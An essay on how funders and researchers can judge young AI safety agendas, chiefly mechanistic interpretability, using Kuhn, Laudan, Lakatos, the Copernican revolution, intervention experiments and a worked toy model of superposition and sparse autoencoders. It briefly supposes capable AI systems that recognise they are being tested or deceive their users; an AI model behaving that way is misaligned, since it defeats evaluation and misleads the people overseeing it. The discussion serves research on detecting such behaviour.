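# Judging early AI safety research before shared measures of success exist

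## What it means to judge research without agreed measures

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or aims that their developers never intended. Some researchers look inside trained models to learn how they reach their answers, some design tests for dangerous behaviour, and others work out the mathematics of idealised agents. Most of this work belongs to a research agenda, a connected set of questions, methods and assumptions that a group pursues over several years.

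Elsewhere in machine learning, people mostly compare work by benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. If two image classifiers take the same test, the one that makes fewer errors is better, at least on that test. Young safety agendas can seldom be compared this way. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two groups. One group wants to break the internal activity of a language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) into parts that a person can read, and it reports how many parts it has labeled. The other wants to catch models that deceive their users, and it reports how many it caught in staged tests. Both may be doing well by their own count, but the counts have no common unit, so the foundation has to choose between the groups without a shared measure.

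Researchers make the same decision when they choose how to spend their own time. Daniel Tan used to work on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) explained why he was switching to more empirical work. He wanted to understand powerful systems at a high level, in terms of their goals and beliefs. He cared how a model stores a particular fact or does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) only as far as the insight would carry over to those larger questions, and he had no measure of whether it would.

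### Why a shared measure is missing

Much safety research concerns systems more capable than any built so far. A group can test a method of supervision on today's models, but the main question is whether it will work on later ones, and researchers disagree about how far the evidence carries over. Some think a method that works now will probably work on stronger systems with adjustments. Others think success now is almost no evidence of that, since a sufficiently capable system could fail in ways that a weaker one cannot, for instance by recognising that it is being tested. Only people who lean towards the optimistic view can therefore treat a benchmark on current models as a measure of progress.

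A separate problem for interpretability is that nobody knows the right answer, and stronger models will not change that. People score an image classifier against labels they supply, but the inside of a trained network has no labels. Training set its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), and no engineer wrote down what each one is for. Without ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the method under test, a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one.

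Tan (2024), in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, considers studying a microprocessor the way neuroscientists study a brain, by knocking out parts and watching what changes. He writes that these lesion experiments completely fail to reveal the chip's structure. We can see that they fail only because engineers understand the chip at every level and can check the results against its design. Tan also describes a thought experiment by the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, about a unit in a network that tracks the entropy of a physical system. An investigator who has never heard of entropy notices that the unit responds to warmth, then that it also responds when two gases mix. These observations are correct, but without the concept that connects them, the investigator classifies the unit as a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things.

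Judging research also depends on which danger it should reduce. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 survey, found that the large laboratories were betting most on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. It adds that this bet depends on there being no huge jump in capabilities and no irreversible failure of generalisation. Someone who fears such a jump can accept every reported result and still think the money should go elsewhere. The survey also calls the field uncoordinated and only partly paradigmatic.

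### Kuhn's stages of a science

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it for a scientific achievement that was unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* and Franklin's work on electricity are among his examples. A paradigm in this sense is a concrete piece of work, with its laws, applications and instruments, and newcomers learn the field by studying it. Because they all learn from the same work, they commit to the same rules and standards and seldom disagree openly about fundamentals.

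Safety researchers call a field pre-paradigmatic when its members do not yet share basic concepts, methods and standards for good work. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* applies the label to AI safety as a whole, using an American Psychological Association definition that describes a science "at a primitive stage of development".

Kuhn's example of such a stage is physical optics before Newton. One school took light to be particles that bodies give off. Another took it to be a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and yet another explained it as an interaction between that medium and something the eye sends out. Each school gave most weight to the phenomena its theory explained best, and explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. Every writer started again from the foundations and was fairly free to choose supporting experiments, since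 there was no standard set of phenomena that everyone had to explain. If a patron in 1650 had asked the schools for their successes, each could have given a respectable list.

Observation also suffers without a paradigm. Kuhn argues that all the facts that might bear on a subject then look about equally relevant, so people collect the ones that are easiest to find. For example, almost no early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it. The bouncing looked mechanical, and people only later recognised it as electrical repulsion.

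After one school wins, a period of normal science begins. The winning theory does not have to explain everything. Franklin's, for example, never quite accounted for how two negatively charged bodies repel each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm gives researchers puzzles and the tools for solving them. This work accumulates, and Kuhn stresses in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* that it does not aim at novelty. New phenomena still turn up, and some are anomalies, observations or difficulties that a research programme should explain but cannot. Scientists do not drop a theory at the first anomaly. They modify it, often ad hoc, until the conflict seems to go away, as Kuhn discusses again later in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. When they lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with its most worrying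 anomalies, the field is in crisis, and a revolution may follow.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Before Franklin, one group of electricians held that electricity was a fluid. Kuhn says that this theory could scarcely explain the attractions and repulsions already known. But thinking of electricity as a fluid led several people to try to bottle it. The result was the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, which at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Franklin's success in explaining the jar then became the best argument for his own theory.

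To judge whether it was reasonable to work on the fluid theory, it helps to use the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it, which *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) restates and refines. Accepting an idea means treating it as if it were true, based on evidence and confirmation. Pursuing it means judging that it deserves further work. A doctor who orders a blood test for an illness the patient probably doesn't have is pursuing the diagnosis without accepting it. She thinks the diagnosis would matter if it were right, and that the test costs little.

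Duerr and Fischer, borrowing from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, list several ways to pursue a hypothesis: making it precise, working out how it bears on related hypotheses, trying it in fields where nobody has used it, and deriving and testing its consequences. Scientists can do all of this without believing the hypothesis. They even pursue ideas they know to be false, such as the Ising model of magnetism, which grossly distorts real magnets but which physicists still find well worth exploring.

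The standards for pursuing a theory also differ from those for accepting it. An analogy can be a good reason to try out a theory when, as is often the case, nobody has evidence yet, even though it is a poor reason to accept one. Rival ideas can also coexist more easily at this stage, since they may be promising in different areas. Duerr and Fischer say that early success with the evidence is a reason to pursue an idea, but so are simplicity and the power to unify, which many philosophers distrust as reasons for belief. So they resist the conclusion that pursuit is just acceptance by a lower standard.

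*Towards a Richer Model of Man* (1978), a critique of Laudan, objects that pursuit comes in degrees. Reading an account of a new theory is pursuit in a weak sense, and it may end in total rejection. A three-month grant and a ten-year laboratory are both pursuit, but they can hardly require the same reasons. Laudan's rule was to pursue whichever research tradition makes progress fastest. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* with cognitive science in mind, another field that people at the time doubted was worth pursuing.

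Safety researchers already use the distinction under another name. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue, one participant is content with substantial "industrial policy" for the field, meaning support for work that seems promising but cannot yet compete with other methods. The same participant insists that the final comparison with those methods still matters. Someone could hold both views without believing that interpretability works.

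### Is interpretability pre-paradigmatic?

Lee Sharkey, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has always had a paradigm, which it took from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of minds as networks of simple units. It inherited the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can spread over many neurons. Its methods are similar too. To find out what an artificial neuron does, researchers look for the inputs that excite it most, as Hubel and Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. They also switch off parts of a network and watch the effect, much as neuroscientists cool or burn tissue. Sharkey thinks the field also shares neuroscience's standards for what counts as a contribution, such as the discovery in 2005 of a neuron in a brain that responds to Jennifer Aniston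 and in 2021 of one in an artificial network that responds to Donald Trump.

He concedes that computational neuroscience has not made very much progress, so the inheritance is a mixed blessing. He also concedes that interpretability could validly count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning, where interpretability researchers have had to fight for recognition and for an agreed body of facts.

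The year before, Tan had asked instead how good the available paradigms are. He drew three requirements from Kuhn: there should be good reason to believe a paradigm, it should apply to many different cases, and later work should be able to build on it. He then scored the paradigms out of five, calling his thoughts rough and unpolished.

| Candidate | Reason to believe it | Generality | Room to build on it |
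|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mathematical framework, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2021, breaks the computation of a transformer (the design behind current language models) into many nearly linear circuits. Tan thinks it describes the model at the wrong level. He compares it to a complete account of an organism's chemistry, from which a biologist still could not tell whether the animal has goals. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity. A failed search for such a direction proves little, since the dataset or the choice of model may be at fault, so researchers mostly invoke the hypothesis after a search has succeeded. Superposition is the hypothesis that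 a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Tan expects it to be essentially correct but thinks that nobody has yet ruled out the leading alternatives.

Sharkey and Tan disagree less than their titles suggest. In the comments under Sharkey's post, the researcher Adam Shai guessed that many people who say "pre-paradigmatic" really mean that interpretability has no good paradigm right now, and he wondered whether the disagreement was only semantic. Sharkey replied that he was not sure the question made much difference to what anyone should do. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what other word could describe a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. The label may also be largely confined to effective altruists and rationalists, two communities with a long interest in AI risk. An alignment researcher commenting on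 *Paradigm-building from first principles* reported seeing it almost only on their forums.

Kuhn says that people who share a paradigm seldom disagree about fundamentals, yet Sharkey's list of unsolved problems begins with the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature", the field's basic unit. He takes this as a sign of crisis. But disagreement about fundamentals is typical both of fields in crisis and of fields that have never had a paradigm, so we can't use it to tell which kind this is. Sharkey's historical evidence is better. For a few years, many groups used the same technique and published fixes for its known defects, which looks a lot like normal science.

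It makes little difference to the foundation with two applicants who is right. Under the standard that Sharkey says the field inherited, a result is publishable if it shows that some neuron appears to take part in an interesting computation. A reviewer cannot use that standard to judge how complete the explanation is or which of two programmes is ahead.

### The objection from a practical goal

Some safety researchers think Kuhn is the wrong guide. His cases come mostly from sciences that aimed at discovery, where rival schools can disagree about what would count as an explanation. On this view, safety researchers agree on the goal, which is advanced AI that does not cause a catastrophe, and are confused only about how to reach it. That would make them more like the engineers of the Apollo programme than the opticians before Newton.

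Kuhn gives the objection some support. He remarks that new sciences usually acquire their journals, societies and place in the curriculum along with a first paradigm, but he exempts medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an external social need. If safety research is like medicine in this respect, its growing number of conferences and courses is weak evidence that it has a paradigm.

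The objection is right that a shared goal can partly replace a shared theory. Tan grants that paradigms need not all be fully rigorous so long as they measurably improve alignment. His example is circuit breakers, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity when it heads towards harmful output. But a shared goal provides a shared measure only where people can see whether a piece of work has brought the goal closer. Rocket engineers could fire an engine on a test stand, and doctors can count how many patients recover. Safety researchers who worry about future systems have no test as direct, and they agree less about their goal once they have to name the catastrophe they expect. The objection also applies less to interpretability than to the rest of the field, since interpretability researchers try to explain an existing object, as natural scientists do.

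### Results, methods and agendas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* credits Kuhn with changing the unit of appraisal from single theories to something larger that persists through small changes of theory. This let him distinguish a revision from a wholesale rejection. Anyone judging safety research similarly needs to be clear about whether they are judging a result, a method or an agenda, because "does it work?" means something different for each.

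A result is a claim about a particular case, such as that a certain neuron in a certain model responds to Donald Trump. The claim is true or false, and judging it means deciding whether to accept it.

A method is a procedure for producing results. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. One sound result does not show that a method is reliable, since its inventors may have presented the one case where it happened to work. The reviewer wants to know how often the method is right, on which models, and whether it serves the purpose better than something simpler.

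An agenda is larger still. It might be a plan to break a network's activity into features, roughly the properties of the input that the network represents, and so understand the network well enough to trust it. A funder can ask whether the plan deserves more work, and how much, but not whether it is true.

Judging a method doesn't necessarily tell us whether the research agenda behind it is worth pursuing. Sharkey reports mixed results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, but he still aims to explain networks piece by piece. To find better pieces, he proposes parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activity. Someone can also have reason to leave an agenda that has produced good results. Tan thought it was cool that researchers had worked out how a model does modular addition, but heeventually changed agendas anyway.

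## What successful predictions can and cannot show early on

If a research agenda deserves support for what it may become, it seems unfair to mark it down for predicting little today. The usual historical example is Copernicus, though the common account of his case is only partly right and understates how much predictions mattered. In 1543 he published a theory in which the Earth moves around the Sun. According to the common account, it predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred theory, so astronomers who judged it by its predictions then would have rejected the better idea.

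### How accurate the planetary tables were

Astronomers in the sixteenth century used a theory to calculate general tables, then used the tables to calculate an ephemeris, which lists each planet's predicted position in the sky for each day. The Alfonsine tables of the thirteenth century were based on Ptolemy's theory, and the Prutenic tables of 1551 were based on Copernicus's.

The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared several ephemerides with modern calculations of where the planets were. Those based on Ptolemy's theory sometimes put Mars 5 degrees from its true position, about ten times the width of the full Moon. In 1625 the Copernican error for Mars was still nearly 5 degrees, so by this measure the new theory was no improvement. But Gingerich notes elsewhere that errors this large occurred for only a few weeks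 every 32 years, and that apparently nobody noticed them until Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the age, did in 1593.

Tycho's notebooks also cover more ordinary nights. Between 1564 and 1601 he repeatedly compared his observations with both theories' predictions, and Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* counts how often each theory came closer. Longitude is a planet's position along the Sun's yearly path through the sky, and latitude is its distance above or below that path. The table leaves out ties.

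| Body | Longitude: Copernicus closer | Longitude: Ptolemy closer | Latitude: Copernicus closer | Latitude: Ptolemy closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 51 | 7 | 17 | 38 |
| Jupiter | 35 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| Saturn | 30 | 16 | 17 | 22 |
| Mercury | 20 | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| Venus | 11 | 19 | 6 | 20 |
| Moon | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sun | 15 | 54 | – | – |

Copernicus predicted the longitudes of the three outer planets much more accurately, while Ptolemy did better on their latitudes and on the Sun. The size of the errors also matters. On 6 June 1591, Ptolemy's theory put Mars more than 4 degrees from where Tycho saw it, while the Copernican error was about an eighth of a degree. All 15 of Tycho's comparisons for Saturn in 1600 favoured Ptolemy, but never by more than a twelfth of a degree. The counts also overstate the evidence, because Tycho often observed the same planet several times within a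 few weeks, and the theory that was more accurate on one day was usually still more accurate a few days later.

Inference concludes that astronomers had a good and purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory. I think the notebooks support a weaker conclusion. Gingerich already knew that Tycho's comparisons usually favoured Copernicus, so the two accounts mostly differ over whether to look at the worst errors or the typical ones. Tycho had all these numbers but never accepted that the Earth moves, and proposed instead that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. His system can place the planets in the same directions in the sky as the Copernican one, so no table of planetary positions could decide between them.

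### What Copernicus offered instead

When Gingerich counted only the circles that determine longitude, he got 18 for Copernicus's system and 15 for Ptolemy's. He rejects as a myth the claim in many popular histories that Copernicus's system was simpler, with 34 circles in place of Ptolemy's 80. Kuhn says in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that calculating a planet's position took about as much labour with either system.

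Copernicus's system explained the general pattern of the planets' motions more simply than Ptolemy's. Mars, for example, normally drifts in one direction against the stars, but sometimes it turns back for some weeks. Ptolemy explained this by placing the planet on a small circle whose centre travels along a larger one. In Copernicus's system, Mars only seems to turn back because the faster Earth overtakes it. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain such broad features, while Ptolemy needed two.

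Copernicus could also work out the relative sizes of the orbits. Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun. If Venus circles the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, then at that greatest separation our line of sight is tangent to its orbit, so it makes a right angle with the line from Venus to the Sun. The radius of Venus's orbit is therefore sin 46°, or about 0.72, times the radius of the Earth's. The other orbits can also be measured against the Earth's, which puts them all on a single scale. Ptolemy could get a similar ratio from the same observation, but for him it was the ratio between Venus's own two circles. He could double the size of both without changing any predicted direction, so his astronomy didn't determine how large Venus's circles were compared with those of Mars.

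Copernicus thought this was the main failing of the old astronomy. In his preface he compares it to a figure put together from well-drawn limbs that belong to different bodies. Kuhn reads the preface as a classic description of a field in crisis. Gingerich doubts that there was a crisis. He recalculated the Alfonsine tables and found that they used Ptolemy's scheme without the extra circles that astronomers had supposedly kept adding to save it. The mismatch Copernicus described had existed since about the year 150. If Gingerich is right, Copernicus wasn't responding to a new failure of prediction.

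Copernicus's idea also contradicted the accepted physics of his time, and he had no alternative physics to offer. The accepted physics explained falling stones, water pumps and the movement of clouds, and it depended on the Earth being stationary.

### Kuhn does not dismiss accuracy

In the same essay, Kuhn names five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, so that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, with consequences well beyond the observations it was designed to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated. And it should be fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or to unnoticed connections between known ones.

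He calls accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five, partly because it is less ambiguous than the others and partly because scientists are especially unwilling to give up predictive and explanatory power. But he thinks accuracy alone is seldom or never enough to settle a choice between theories, because rival theories can each be accurate about different things. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of the older phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory did not. A chemist choosing between them on accuracy first had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

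In the later chapters of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn describes how a new paradigm wins people over. Its supporters most commonly claim that they can solve the problem that put the old paradigm in crisis, and when this claim is justified, it is often their most effective argument. It is especially persuasive when the new predictions are strikingly more precise. Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses, and Kuhn counts the accuracy of Kepler's 1627 tables as a major reason he won astronomers over. Predicting unexpected phenomena also persuades people. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus should show phases like the Moon's. Galileo saw them through a telescope in 1610, and Kuhn says such observations won many converts, particularly among non-astronomers.

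The earliest supporters had none of this. Kuhn writes that someone who adopts a new paradigm early must often do so against the record of solved problems, knowing only that the old paradigm has failed to solve a few. He calls this a decision made on faith. Kepler is an example. The philosopher Crupi quotes the physicist Carlo Rovelli as saying that Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory before it predicted better than Ptolemy's. Kuhn adds that if nobody had found other reasons to work on Copernicus's theory, nobody would have later made it more accurate, and people might have forgotten Copernicus.

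Kuhn's early converts had reasons to pursue the theory before the evidence obliged anyone to accept it. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, points out that on Kuhn's account the success of a new paradigm is at first largely a promise, and that much of normal science fulfills that promise by bringing predictions closer to observations. This can take a long time. Newton's theory did not fit the Moon's orbit until 1750, some 60 years after he published it, and in the meantime some scientists proposed changing his law of gravitation. Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, even argues that a false prediction can be a good sign, since only a strong framework lets scientists set up puzzles precise enough to get wrong.

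Weak predictions still matter in a young programme. We remember Copernicus because his theory worked out. There must have been many other inaccurate theories whose supporters also had faith in them, and most of those aren't in the textbooks. His case shows that a promising theory can begin with unimpressive predictions, but not how often theories with unimpressive predictions are promising, which a funder would like to know.

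### Lakatos and the demand for new facts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a firmer rule than faith for judging research programmes, by which he meant series of theories that share core assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers protect the core by changing the assumptions around it. Lakatos accepted this but judged a programme by what the changes achieved. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts that others have already found. It is progressive if its new versions predict facts that nobody expected and at least some of those predictions prove correct. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758, after both men had died.

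A programme has to meet a higher standard to replace a rival. It must explain the rival's earlier successes and add new facts that experiments have confirmed, according to Rational Realm's *A Historical Introduction to the Philosophy of Science*, a summary of John Losee's textbook. Lakatos did not expect this of a young programme. In his 1970 essay on the methodology of research programmes, he warned against discarding one merely because it had not yet overtaken a powerful rival. He also thought a young programme could take decades to become progressive.

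Lakatos and Elie Zahar later argued that even a known fact should count as new if a theory explains it without having been designed to do so. People had known for centuries that planets sometimes appear to reverse direction, so Copernicus did not predict this in the ordinary sense. By Lakatos and Zahar's definition, however, he had new facts from the start, because the reversal follows from putting the Earth in motion, while Ptolemy had to add a circle to produce it. Machine learning researchers use the same idea when they test a model on examples that they did not use to train it.

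Kuhn and Lakatos disagree about how far rules can settle a choice between theories. Lakatos thought that Kuhn had turned such choices into a matter of mob psychology. Kuhn replied that scientists have good reasons for their choices, but can apply the same criteria differently without any of them making a mistake. He also called Lakatos's reasoning circular, because Lakatos defended his method by its fit with the history of science but wrote that history from the standpoint of his own method. The oxygen theory is hard to reconcile with the condition that a new theory must explain all of its rival's successes, because its supporters for a time lost the rival's explanation of why metals are alike.

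Kuhn and Lakatos agree about most of what matters for a young programme. Neither would drop one for a single failed prediction. Rational Realm notes that Lakatos faulted his teacher Karl Popper on this point, because Popper's standards made it irrational for Newton's followers to carry on when Mercury's orbit did not fit. Kuhn and Lakatos also both value new phenomena, and Kuhn's criterion of fruitfulness overlaps with much of what Lakatos meant by new facts. So neither supports the claim that predictions are irrelevant early on. They allow a young programme to predict less well overall than an established one, but still expect it to make some predictions that could turn out wrong. Lakatos set no date by which a programme has to succeed, which makes it hard to say when to give up.

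### Three things that prediction can mean in interpretability

Interpretability researchers use the word "prediction" for at least three different achievements, and they are not equally hard.

The easiest predictive success is reproducing a model's internal activity. With a sparse autoencoder, for example, researchers rebuild the activity from the autoencoder's dictionary and measure how much the result differs from the original. This measurement is useful, but a low error can be misleading because a dictionary can reproduce activity closely even if its items do not match anything the model uses. Similarly, a combination of enough circles can approximate almost any repeating path of a planet, whatever actually moves the planet.

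Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder. Researchers claim that some part of the model represents a particular thing, predict how changing that part will change the output, and then make the change. If they are wrong about what the part represents, their prediction will usually be wrong too.

The hardest kind of prediction is forecasting how a model will behave in new situations from what researchers have found inside it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied an image model with neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that the model might confuse the two. When they stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

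In a similar case, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model determines where to break a line of text (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). They found that the model tracks the number of characters since the last break. They also found that certain short strings, such as the @@ that appears in lists of code changes, interfere with this count, so inserting them into ordinary text made the model worse at predicting where the line should end.

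In both cases the researchers learned something about behaviour that they could check without looking inside the model again. But they predicted only narrow mistakes. Safety researchers would like to predict, for example, whether a model will deceive its users once it has more power, and predicting mistakes involving apples and line breaks is little evidence that anyone can do that.

### Replacing Texas with California

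Interventions are harder tests to pass than reproduction and much easier to carry out than forecasts about future behaviour. A good example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin".

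A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may answer "Austin" because it has seen the two cities together so often that it goes straight from one to the other. Or it may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas. The answer is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

To find out, the researchers used circuit tracing. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from features that people can try to label, and drew a graph of which features influenced which others on this sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour Austin. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. This suggested that the model uses both paths, and that the one through Texas contributes to the answer.

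The graph describes the substitute, however, which may work differently from the original model, so the researchers tested the original too. They left the word Dallas in place, suppressed the activity they had labeled Texas, and put in the activity for California, taken from another sentence. If the model relied only on the direct path, it should still have answered Austin. If the change had merely damaged the model, it could have answered anything. It answered Sacramento, as it should have if the labels were right and the route through Texas mattered. Putting in Georgia produced Atlanta, and putting in the Byzantine Empire produced Constantinople, although places that are not US states required a stronger change.

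I find this fairly convincing, mainly because Sacramento is a specific answer. Breaking a random part of the model may well stop it from outputting Austin, but is very unlikely to make it output the capital of California. The result also counts as a new fact in Lakatos's sense, since the researchers did not use the altered runs to draw the graph.

The successful prediction in the Dallas case is evidence about only one step in one kind of sentence. The researchers also chose how strongly to make the change, and the test gets easier to pass if people can keep increasing the strength until the expected answer appears. The case shows how well the method can work, but the researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we shouldn't assume that it usually works this well.

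A successful intervention also does not prove that the label is right. In Bushnaq's thought experiment about a unit that tracks entropy, an investigator who mistook it for a detector of warmth could turn it up and correctly predict many of the effects. The investigator would discover the mistake only in a case where entropy rises but warmth does not, such as the mixing of two gases. An intervention is therefore a much better test when researchers choose a case in which the most plausible wrong label would lead to a different prediction.

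### What a young programme should be able to predict

Much of the case for leniency towards young sciences comes from examples where the decisive observation was out of reach. When Copernicus published, astronomers could not experiment on planets, and it took 67 years and the invention of the telescope before anyone saw the phases of Venus. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can read every weight of a model they have access to, change any part of it, and run it again within minutes. They therefore have little reason to delay testing a claim about what a part does.

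I think funders can ask for successful interventions from the beginning, as long as they ask for only a few and don't expect them to cover the whole model. Before running an experiment, the researchers should write down the output they expect, the strength of the change, and what would happen if the most plausible rival explanation were true. They should also report how many forecasts they made and how many failed, since anyone who tries enough interventions will have some successes to report. A programme that gets a third of its forecasts right may well deserve more work, especially if a rival explanation would have got almost none of them right.

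Reliable forecasts of behaviour in new situations depend on knowing most of the mechanisms that matter, including those that nobody has looked for. Early researchers understand only a few, so it would be unreasonable to demand such forecasts from them. But they can try narrow forecasts, as Goh and colleagues did with the apple. If the agenda aims to make future systems safe, it will eventually need much broader ones, even if its interventions are good.

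Some safety research, such as the mathematics of idealised agents, has no model to intervene on, so researchers cannot test it by replacing a model's representation of Texas with one of California. A funder who insisted on interventions would only push these researchers towards work that is easier to test. The funder can still ask whether a theory has consequences that they did not build into it, and whether any of those consequences could turn out to be false.

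## Resolving anomalies: from single neurons to parameter decomposition

A young programme that predicts less than its rivals may still deserve work if it removes a difficulty that has stopped them. This is easy to claim, though, because researchers with a new method can look around afterwards for a difficulty that it happens to remove. Five questions make it harder to get away with:

- Did somebody describe the anomaly before the solution existed?
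- Does the solution follow from the programme's own ideas, or did researchers add it only to make the problem go away?
- Does it hold in experiments or only in theory?
- Which earlier explanations do researchers lose by adopting it?
- What new anomalies does it bring?

A programme can still be worth pursuing if it does badly on one of the last two questions. Chemists lost an explanation of why metals are alike when they adopted the oxygen theory, but they were still right to adopt it. However, a reviewer who looks only at the gains will overrate almost every new method. Mechanistic interpretability is a good field for trying out these questions because its researchers have already replaced their basic unit of explanation once and may be about to do so again.

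### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In the 2010s, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain image models neuron by neuron. They labelled each neuron by the images that activated it most. With enough labels, they could read the weights between neurons as steps in a computation, such as detecting a car from its wheels and windows. Sharkey calls this the field's first wave and dates it from about 2012 to 2021. Some deep learning researchers doubted that there was any interesting structure to find, so just documenting some was a contribution at the time.

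Polysemantic neurons made it hard to interpret networks one neuron at a time. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a strong weight from it to a later neuron could carry information about either, and we can't tell which by giving the neuron a single label. Sharkey believes that Nguyen and colleagues first identified such neurons in deep networks in 2016, and that Chris Olah was the first to stress, in 2018, how much trouble they caused for the programme.

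The favoured explanation was superposition. Gabriel Goh wrote about the idea in 2016, and in 2018 Olah and colleagues used it to explain polysemantic neurons, probably for the first time. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it closely in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and a practical method followed within about a year. Researchers had therefore documented the anomaly well before anyone had a solution to promote.

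### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model in that work takes a list of feature strengths, squeezes it into fewer numbers, and tries to restore the original list:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds five strengths between 0 and 1. The matrix W turns them into two numbers, the activity of the model's two hidden neurons. Its transpose Wᵀ turns those back into five scores, b adds a constant to each score, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

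Two neurons could store two of the features perfectly and ignore the other three. But if features are rarely present, training often gives each of the five its own direction in the plane, with the directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon.

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. For neighbours it is cos 72° = 0.31, and for the other pairs it is cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, its neighbours each get a false score of 0.31. Setting b to −0.31 removes these false scores. The table shows the results when the features are present at full strength.

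| Features present | Scores for features 1 to 5 | Output after adding b and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The output for a single feature is too weak, but the model can correct this by making the directions about 1.2 long and lowering b to about −0.45. The error in the last row is worse. When features 1 and 3 are present, the model misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. Whether superposition is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present in 5 percent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 2 percent of inputs, but this rises to 81 percent if each is present half the time.

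The toy model also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. The first hidden neuron holds the horizontal coordinate, which is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Its activity changes with all five, even if the features have nothing in common. This follows from putting five directions into a space with two axes and requires no extra assumption.

But in the toy model, the researchers chose the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so the example shows that a network can use superposition, but not that language models do. Tan's complaint that the leading alternatives have not been ruled out applies here.

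### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers should stop labelling neurons and look for directions instead. There would be more directions than neurons, and only a few would be active at a time. Sparse autoencoders are one way to find them.

Let a be the activity at some point in the model, a vector of d numbers. The autoencoder has a dictionary of m items, where m is usually much larger than d. It first computes a strength for each item, then adds the items up in those proportions to rebuild the activity:

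f = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + g

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training sets these directions, the matrix E, and the constants c and g so as to minimise the following loss, averaged over many inputs:

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity. The other term penalizes every active item in proportion to its strength, and λ controls the size of the penalty.

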